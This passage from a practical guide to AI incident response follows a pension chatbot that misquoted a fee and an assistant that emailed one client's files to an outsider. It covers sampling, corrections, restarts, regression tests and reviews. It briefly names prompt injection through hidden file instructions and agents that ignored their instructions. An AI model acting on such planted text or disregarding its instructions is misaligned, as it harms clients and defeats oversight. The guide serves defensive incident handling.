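How much the administrator owes depends on the remedy. If it honours the £25 figure, each customer who transferred gets £125 back. If it only has to put customers where they would have been without the false statement, those who would have transferred anyway may have lost nothing. Paying all fifteen would cost at most £1,875, which is less than arguing would cost. The distinction matters more with larger errors. If a chatbot overstated somebody's pension by £3,000 a year, the administrator could hardly pay that for life, and the remedy would depend on what the person did because of the error, such as retiring early.

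### How far back to look

A look-back review is a check of how many earlier outputs contain the same error. Suppose the pension price list is one of several outdated documents in the chatbot's collection. The chatbot has sent 12,000 messages since the spring, and the administrator wants to know how many contain an out-of-date figure.

Staff check 100 randomly chosen messages against the documents in force when each was sent, and find three wrong. The best estimate for all 12,000 is therefore 3%, or 360 messages, but a sample this small leaves a wide margin of error.

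The usual 95% range for the true error rate runs from 0.62% to 8.5%. A sample of 100 would have a 2.5% chance of containing three or more wrong messages if the true rate were 0.62%, and the same chance of containing three or fewer if it were 8.5%. For 12,000 messages, that means between about 75 and about 1,000 wrong ones.

A larger sample narrows the range. This table assumes that 3% are wrong each time and that checking a message takes three minutes:

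| Messages checked | Wrong | Estimate for 12,000 | 95% range | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 360 | 75 to 1,000 | 5 hours |
| 400 | 12 | 360 | 190 to 620 | 20 hours |
| 1,000 | 30 | 360 | 240 to 510 | 50 hours |
| 12,000 | All found, if reviewers miss none | No estimate needed | None | 600 hours |

After five hours of work, the incident lead can tell that the errors affect more than two or three customers. Even the low end of the range, 75, justifies stopping the chatbot from giving figures. If the sample had contained no errors, about 350 messages could still have been wrong by the 3/*n* rule.

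An organisation that checks a sample, reports "an error rate of about 3%" and stops has measured the harm but not corrected it. The sample identifies three affected customers, while roughly 357 others still have a wrong figure and don't know it.

An organisation should use sampling to decide how serious a problem is, how many staff to assign and whether a suspected error exists. Sampling may also be enough when the error could not have hurt anyone, such as a wrong opening time from last month. The organisation should check everything when one undetected error could cause somebody to lose their home, health or court case, or when there are few enough items to read them all. Sullivan & Cromwell did not sample its filings, and a sample would not have satisfied a judge.

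Staff can often narrow the search for wrong messages. If the chatbot's log records which documents each answer drew on, they can pull out every message that used an outdated one. Suppose this finds 900 of 12,000 messages. Staff read all 900, then check a random 300 of the remaining 11,100 to test whether the filter missed any errors. This takes 60 hours, compared with 600 to read every message. If none of the 300 is wrong, up to about 110 wrong messages could remain among the rest. If the 300 do contain errors, staff need a wider filter.

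The sample has to be random, because the first hundred messages in the log may all come from one week, before the documents went out of date. If a document changed in June, it is better to sample the months before and after separately, because combining them hides a high error rate in the later period. Reviewers also miss some errors. If they miss one wrong message in five, the estimate of 360 should be raised to 450. A second person can recheck part of the sample, without seeing the first person's answers, to get some idea of how often this happens.

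AI can help sort the messages, but the model that made the error may miss it. Before using any model for this, staff should test it on messages they already know to be wrong.

If nobody can work out who received the wrong figure, the administrator can write to everyone as a last resort. This is better than saying nothing, but about 97% of the messages in this example were correct, so most recipients would get a warning that does not concern them, and many would ignore it.

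### Whether to name AI as the cause

Organisations tend to make one of two mistakes when they correct an error involving AI. Some don't mention the AI and then look evasive when its use emerges, as Deloitte did. Others write that the mistake was "due to an AI error", and readers may then ask who decided to use the AI.

An organisation can tell customers how it produced a wrong statement before it knows why the statement was wrong. The administrator knows on the first day that an AI chatbot gave the £25 answer, but may need weeks to establish why it used the old price list. Customers should also know that the answer came from a chatbot, because they may have asked it other questions. The organisation can say from the start, "Our website assistant, which uses AI, told you that the fee was £25", which is accurate and doesn't blame anyone else.

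Some corrections have little reason to mention AI. If an employee used a chatbot to tidy the grammar of a letter but typed the wrong fee by hand, mentioning AI in the correction would mislead the reader. If there is real doubt about whether AI contributed to the error, the organisation should disclose that AI was used and say that its role is not yet known.

### Apologising before the facts are complete

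An organisation can apologise on the first day for what it already knows it did wrong, which is usually giving somebody wrong information. Like a first notice to a regulator, the apology should leave out unconfirmed causes and unsupported reassurance, and give a date for the next update. The organisation should send that update on time even if it can only report that staff are still checking.

Lawyers often want to cut the apology because a claimant can quote "we were negligent" in court, and an insurer may object to an admission made without its consent. In England and Wales, however, section 2 of the Compensation Act 2006 provides that an apology or an offer of redress is not by itself an admission of negligence or breach of statutory duty. British Columbia and most other Canadian provinces go further and keep apologies out of evidence in civil cases. In the United States, many state laws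 protect only expressions of sympathy, and often only in medical cases. Section 2 of the English Act does not mention breach of contract, and a claimant can still use the facts in a letter of apology.

On the other side are professional duties of candour, meaning duties to volunteer the truth about one's own mistakes:

- American lawyers must correct a false statement of material fact or law that they have made to a court. Wilbur notes that the American Bar Association has reminded its members that duties of competence and candour extend fully to AI-generated text.
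- Solicitors in England must put matters right if they can, as well as being open with the client.
- Accountants in many countries follow an international code of ethics. An accountant who finds out that they are associated with materially misleading information must take steps to end that association, for instance by having it corrected.
- British doctors and nurses must tell a patient when something has gone wrong with their care, apologise and explain the likely effects.

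Some firms do more than correct the error. In May 2026 the law firm Pinsent Masons referred itself to the solicitors' regulator after hallucinations reached a court, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026).

Caution and candour usually conflict less than they seem to. The customer already has the chatbot's statement about the £25 in writing, so admitting it concedes nothing new. Most of the legal risk comes from words that characterise the facts, such as "negligent", "reckless" or "in breach", which a correction does not need. A lawyer reviewing the draft should be allowed to remove those words, but not the facts, the apology or the date of the next update.

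The two do conflict when a review finds errors that nobody has complained about. Each letter telling a customer about an error may lead to a claim that would otherwise never have arisen. A professional with a duty of candour has to send it anyway. Other businesses may have more legal room to stay silent, but that room is limited. In English law, silence can amount to misrepresentation if a business lets a customer sign a contract on the strength of a statement it has since found to be false. The review also leaves a record that the business knew, and a spreadsheet of 360 misinformed customers with an empty "date told" column would be very damaging if the business had to hand it over in a lawsuit.

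### A model correction notice

This notice is for a customer who received the wrong pension fee. It assumes that the insurer has agreed to the refund.

> **Correction: the fee for transferring your pension**
>
> On 6 October our website assistant, which uses AI, told you that it costs £25 to transfer your pension. That was wrong. The fee is £150 and has been since 1 April.
>
> We are sorry. You should be able to rely on what our website tells you.
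>
> If you have already transferred and paid £150, we will refund £125 by 30 October. You do not need to do anything. If you have started a transfer and want to stop, call us on the number below and we will tell you whether we can still cancel it. We will not charge you for cancelling. If our answer cost you money in any other way, please tell us.
>
> We have stopped the assistant from answering questions about fees. We do not yet know why it gave you the old figure. We are checking its other answers and will write to you by 13 November to tell you what we found.
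>
> Head of Customer Service, with name and direct telephone number

The first paragraph of the correction gives both the wrong figure and the right one, because many people will read no further. If the organisation has not yet agreed a remedy, it can give a date by which it will make an offer instead of mentioning a refund. It should state the correct fee without waiting for that decision, since a customer may complete a transfer in the meantime.

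A notice to a court or a business client also needs a marked-up copy of the document and a table showing each error beside its correction. A public correction needs the page's address and the dates between which the error was visible.

Somebody then has to check that the notices arrived. Emails bounce and letters go to old addresses, so the list of recipients should record who received the correction, who replied and who still needs a phone call.

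## Returning the system to use and preparing for the next incident

Long before the vendor explains why the assistant attached another client's files, the accounting firm's forty managers will want to know when the assistant can send email again. The firm may never get a full explanation, but it can still restart the assistant if the new safeguards would have stopped the Harcourt email whichever remaining explanation is true.

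### Conditions for a restart

The investigator's list of inferred and unknown causes shows what the safeguards have to cover. For the Harcourt email, four explanations might still be open:

| Possible cause | New line in the prompt | Approval of each outside email | Access to one client's folder at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager's instruction was vague | Probably helps | Stops the email if the approver reads it | Keeps the other client's files out |
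| The assistant confused two similar names | May help | Stops it if the approver checks the attachments | Keeps them out if the manager picks the right folder |
| A file contained hidden instructions | Unreliable | Stops it if the approver reads it | Limits what an attacker can obtain |
| The vendor had changed the model | May stop working after the next change | Works as before | Works as before |

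Approval covers all four causes but depends on someone's attention. Separate folders need less attention, but they wouldn't stop the assistant from sending Harcourt's own papers to the wrong person. The firm therefore needs both, and can restart the assistant once these conditions hold:

1. The harm has stopped, and someone has checked that the copies of the evidence open.
2. Every cause that is still open has at least one safeguard outside the model.
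3. The assistant passes a test built from the incident.
4. Someone watches it more closely for a set period, with written limits for switching it off again.
5. Staff know what has changed and can work without the assistant if they have to.
6. A named person accepts the remaining risk in writing.

An approval step is useful only if it shows the approver the details that were wrong last time, which here are the full outside address and the client's name on each attachment. A box that reads only "Send email?" would have let the two stray files through. The step should cover only the action that failed, because managers who have to approve every search and draft will soon click yes without reading. The firm can test whether they are reading by occasionally sending them a dummy email to approve, with the wrong client's name on an attachment and the address of a mailbox the firm controls.

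The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a gradual return, with leadership approval at key stages and measures of normal and abnormal behaviour. The accounting firm could first restore outside email for five managers, who together make about 25 outside-email requests a month. A month without an error would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 11%. They would need a year to reach 300 requests without an error, enough to put the rate below about 1%. A staged return limits how many clients a second failure could reach, but it gives little evidence that the fault has gone.

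The person who accepts the risk should be someone who answers for the loss if it happens, such as the managing partner, and should not be the engineer who made the repair. A few sentences are enough:

> From 9 November the assistant may send email to outside addresses if a manager approves each message. We do not know why it attached another client's files on 9 October. A manager could still miss a wrong attachment. I accept that risk until 29 January, when this permission ends unless I renew it.

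The end date matters because temporary arrangements tend to become permanent when nobody has to renew them.

### Turning the incident into a regression test

A regression test checks that a fault has not come back after a fix. The isolated copy and dummy tools from the investigation provide most of what the firm needs to run one.

1. **Save the case.** Keep the instruction, the old email thread and the documents, but replace real names and figures with invented ones. The test can then outlive the date on which the firm has to delete the originals.
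2. **Judge what the assistant does.** The test fails if the assistant tries to email an outside address without approval or selects a file from the wrong client. Its wording doesn't matter.
3. **Vary the case.** Use other pairs of similar names and other phrasings, because a repair may work only for "Harcourt".
4. **Include tasks it should complete.** Otherwise an assistant that refuses everything will pass.
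5. **Set the number of runs and the pass mark beforehand**, as for the reruns in the investigation.
6. **Repeat the test** after every change to the model, prompt, tools or documents, and once a month in case the vendor changes something without notice.

The pension administrator's test is simpler. Staff ask the chatbot about the transfer fee in twenty wordings and compare each figure it gives with the current schedule. If they had run the test when the fee changed in the spring, they would probably have found the £25 answer before any customer did.

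### Why a removed permission is stronger than a new instruction

The quickest repair is often a new line in the system prompt, such as "Never email client files without approval". The model might not follow it, just as Summer Yue's agent and the Replit agent did not follow their instructions. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites researchers who want designers to treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce the rules in the system around it.

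Suppose a new instruction to the assistant cuts the share of requests that end in an unapproved email from 24% to 1%. At 200 requests a month, the assistant would still send about two such emails a month, and a test of 50 runs would have a 60% chance of producing none. If the mail service instead refuses outside messages from the assistant's account, no such email leaves that account, whatever the model produces. One attempted message is enough to check the block. Someone should also test other ways the assistant could contact outsiders, such as shared links and calendar invitations.

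Prompt instructions are still useful because permissions can't cover every case. For example, a prompt can tell the assistant to ask when two clients have similar names. The pension chatbot only answers questions, so it has no permission that could be removed. The nearest equivalent is to have ordinary software insert the fee from the current schedule instead of letting the model write it.

### The post-incident review

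The Coalition for Secure AI suggests holding a review within one to two weeks of resolution, which is sensible if that period starts on the day the harm stopped. The last client may not receive a correction until months later, and by then people will have forgotten what they saw. It is also better to hold a second, shorter meeting when the vendor's records arrive.

The review should be blameless, meaning participants start by assuming that people did what seemed sensible given what they knew. The chair asks the manager "What did you expect to happen after you typed the request?" rather than "Why didn't you check?" The manager's answer might show that the assistant had always put files in a folder before, so the manager had no reason to expect an email.

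Each action that comes out of the review needs an owner, a date and some proof that it is finished:

| Action | Owner | Due | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make approval of outside email permanent | IT administrator | 27 October | An unapproved test message fails |
| Limit each team to its own clients' folders | Operations manager | 30 October | A search for another team's client finds nothing |
| Obtain the vendor's record of the full context | Incident lead | 6 November | The record, or a written refusal |
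| Review every AI product before connecting it to client data | Managing partner | 30 November | A signed checklist for the next product |

"Remind staff to take care" doesn't belong in the table, because nobody could show that it had been done or that it had worked.

### Blameless reviews and just culture

A blameless incident meeting can protect people who should be held accountable. In the Harcourt case, a partner connected the assistant to forty mailboxes without a review. If the meeting, which the partner may be chairing, concludes that "the process" failed, the partner never has to answer for that decision.

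Aviation has dealt with this problem for longer. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points to EU Regulation 376/2014, which combines mandatory and voluntary reporting of safety events with a "just culture" and the removal of identifying details. In a just culture, as the regulation defines it, people aren't punished for actions or decisions that fit their training and experience, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts aren't tolerated.

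At the accounting firm, the manager who gave the vague instruction would not be disciplined, but an employee who deleted the chat history to hide it would be. A separate inquiry should handle the deletion so that witnesses can speak freely in the incident review. If the firm had no rule requiring a review, the partner should not be punished, but should still explain the decision and take charge of the repair.

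This reply answers most of the objection, though the comparison with aviation has limits. European airlines must adopt written just-culture rules, while staff at a small firm have only their management's promise. Just culture also protects individuals, not the firm, so it is no defence against a client's claim.

### A one-page incident record

A small organisation can keep each incident on one page. This example is for the Harcourt email:

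| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and title | 2026-07, client files emailed to a lender |
| Times in UTC | Happened 9 October 16.58; noticed 17.25; harm stopped 17.40 |
| System | Mailbox assistant; product and model version as displayed that day |
| What it did | Sent nine files to one outside address |
| What the user asked for | "Get the Harcourt papers ready" |
| Approval | No record found; the manager denies approving it |
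| Permissions | Those it had, and those it used |
| People affected | Two clients and about 40 employees of one of them |
| Severity | First grade, final grade and, for a near miss, potential grade |
| Causes | Each marked established, inferred or unknown |
| Notices and corrections | Recipient, time sent and reply |
| Evidence | Folder, and where the list of hashes is |
| Actions | Owner, date and proof |
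| Restart | Conditions, end date and who accepted the risk |
| Regression test | Its number and the date of the last run |
| Closed | System working; last affected person told |

The permissions row is often the most useful for preventing the next incident, because permissions the assistant had but never used are the easiest to remove.

### An inventory and backups that work

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a complete inventory of AI systems that records the owner, data, risks and importance of each. The firm needs one because it can't switch off a system it doesn't know it has. The firm should also list what each system can read, change, send and spend, which account it uses, how to switch it off and whom to phone at the supplier.

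Staff often adopt AI tools without telling anyone. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* treats this "shadow AI" as a security problem as well as a breach of policy. Asking staff what they use will reveal some of these tools. Checking the mail service's list of connected applications and the last six months of expense claims will probably reveal more.

A firm should test its backups by restoring the data to a separate place, counting the records and timing the restoration. PocketOS had to restore from a copy that was three months old. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) covers a poll for Keepit, which sells backup services. About 90% of organisations had evaluated large-scale recovery at least once, but only 32% tested their plans monthly, and 52% of respondents doubted that their plans covered AI agents. A firm should also keep copies of its AI systems' prompts and settings, which ordinary backups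 may miss.

### In-Q-Tel's nine policy topics

Brennen lists nine topics that an AI incident response policy should address:

1. who takes part in the response
2. who makes decisions during an incident
3. how to carry out triage
4. standard procedures for reproducing and verifying incidents
5. when to watch a faulty system and when to step in
6. chain of custody for the affected systems and data
7. communications during and after the incident
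8. who is accountable for the response
9. who will revise the policy over time

A ten-person firm could cover each topic in two or three sentences. The last topic is easy to skip, but a policy that nobody revises will soon list former staff and products the firm no longer uses. The list has no separate entries for legal deadlines, correcting false statements or deciding when a system may run again, so a firm should add all three.

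### A 60-minute exercise

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented incident. In-Q-Tel's format is a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. In one scenario, a data scientist finds bias in a tool for detecting deepfakes while officials are using it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences.

The exercise below uses the pension administrator. A facilitator reads out each development, and the group has to decide before the next one:

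| Minutes | Development | What the group must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | None | Agree who plays which role and who takes notes |
| 5–15 | At 16.40 on a Friday, a customer complains that the chatbot quoted £25 | Open a record, set the severity and name a lead |
| 15–25 | Two more complaints arrive, and the head of customer service is on a flight | Someone logs in to the real console and points to the control that restricts the chatbot, without using it |
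| 25–35 | The vendor replies that the model is working normally | Write the next question to the vendor, and list the records that could disappear by Monday |
| 35–45 | A journalist has a screenshot and wants a comment within the hour | Write two sentences and name the person who approves them |
| 45–50 | An engineer has deleted the old price list, and the chatbot now says £150 | Decide whether it may answer questions about fees again |
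| 50–60 | None | Write down each gap, with an owner and a date |

The development at minute 45 is misleading. One right answer proves little, and the engineer may have destroyed the best evidence of the cause. The login at minute 15 is the most valuable step, because it replaces a belief about how quickly the system can be halted with a measured time. In ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), 32% of respondents believed they could halt an AI system within an hour.

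Firms that don't want to write their own scenario can use *Test your scenario*, a set of guided exercises from the Australian government for teams without technical knowledge. It includes slides and a facilitator's guide. A small firm doesn't need a larger format like the four-hour exercise CISA ran in 2024, in which more than 50 experts practised sharing information between organisations. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends an exercise every quarter, but for a small firm, two a year and one after any major change of product seems more realistic.

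### How many organisations have tested a plan

Most of the evidence on preparedness comes from organisations that sell related services. Pacific AI, an AI governance company, sponsored Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025), which recruited respondents mainly through newsletters, partners and advertising. Grant Thornton, which sells advice on AI, published the *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), and Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit* adds a breakdown of the survey's results. ISACA, which sells training and credentials, published poll results in *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) and later released a report on cybersecurity, which Mascellino (2026) summarises in *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*.

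| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient Flow, February to May 2025 | 351, of whom 316 worked for organisations interested in generative AI | 54% had an AI incident playbook, but only 36% of firms with up to 500 employees |
| Grant Thornton, February to March 2026 | 950 senior business leaders in the US | 20% had a tested playbook, 48% an untested one, 29% were developing one and 3% had none |
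| ISACA poll, spring 2026 | More than 3,400 people in audit, security and related work | 12% had a documented, regularly tested way to stop or override AI; 39% did not know whether a documented process existed |
| ISACA report, September 2026 | IT and cybersecurity professionals; Mascellino gives no number | 71% had run no AI incident exercise, 3% had mature procedures and 30% had not started |

The surveys asked different questions of different people, so they can't show a trend, but they all found that written plans are much more common than tested ones. Gradient Flow warns that a yes-or-no question can't show how good a playbook is. Having a general incident plan doesn't guarantee readiness either. According to TechTarget's *The incident response mistake 73% of leaders make*, a survey of 600 senior security decision-makers by the response firm Sygnia found that 99% of organisations had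 a formal plan, but 73% of the leaders would not be fully ready to carry it out.

Even organisations that have run exercises may not have practised for these incidents. The scenarios Mascellino lists are data exposure, AI-enabled fraud and phishing, and misuse by staff; none involves an agent that acts without approval or a chatbot that misquotes a fee. However, only 5% of the organisations in Grant Thornton's survey let agents carry out high-stakes decisions without human review, which should limit the damage when an organisation has no plan.

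None of these surveys shows that an AI incident plan reduces harm, because none compares what happened to organisations with and without one. The nearest evidence is a correlation from Kroll, which sells security services. Among organisations with very low cyber maturity, 89% had experienced AI-related security incidents, against 54% of those with very high maturity. This comparison concerns general security and how often incidents happen, so it doesn't measure how well a plan works once an incident has begun. The case for plans rests on individual incidents and long experience with other computer failures. This evidence is enough to justify an hour's exercise, but probably not an expensive programme.

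### Sharing incidents voluntarily

Other firms may be using the same assistant with the same permissions, so an account of the Harcourt email could help them. Sharing it is voluntary and separate from the reports the law requires.

Most of the established channels for sharing information about incidents deal with attacks. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body for companies that build the most capable models, shares information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Many sectors also have an information sharing and analysis centre, where companies exchange warnings about attackers. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) notes that companies work together on security, but that product liability makes information about accidents harder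 to share.

A firm should usually report an accident to the vendor first, because the vendor may be able to protect all its customers. A professional body can pass on an anonymous warning. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and people review them. By May 2026 it held 6,173 reports, many of them about the same events. A firm may find that someone else has already submitted its incident, and can then ask for corrections.

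Before sharing an account, the firm should remove:

- names, contact details and account numbers, including those in screenshots and file properties;
- passwords, access tokens and internal addresses;
- details of a weakness that the vendor has not yet fixed;
- legal advice and anything a client contract keeps confidential;
- exact dates, amounts and unusual details that together would identify a client.

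The description of the incident should keep the details that others can learn from, for example: "An AI assistant at a professional services firm emailed client documents to a third party without approval. The documents included files belonging to another client with a similar name. The assistant's account could send email to any address without confirmation."

*Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that an attacker could cause an incident on purpose so that the resulting report discloses secrets. The paper therefore separates what an organisation logs from what it discloses, and suggests different versions for the public, for technical reconstruction and for a court. For standard reports, it favours broad categories over free text, with enough reports in each category that none stands out. This removes useful detail. An entry that reads "agent, email, confidentiality" exposes nobody, but another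 firm reading it wouldn't know to check whether its own assistant can send email to any address.

Fear of exposure can also stop people from reporting. The paper notes that worries about intellectual property have led to under-reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention. It contrasts this with aviation, which removes identities from reports and protects the people who make them. FMF adds that a sharing scheme should not trigger legal reporting duties by accident. A firm can reduce that risk by checking its duties and sending any required notices before it shares an account of the incident more widely. It should also tell its clients about the incident before it appears in a public database.
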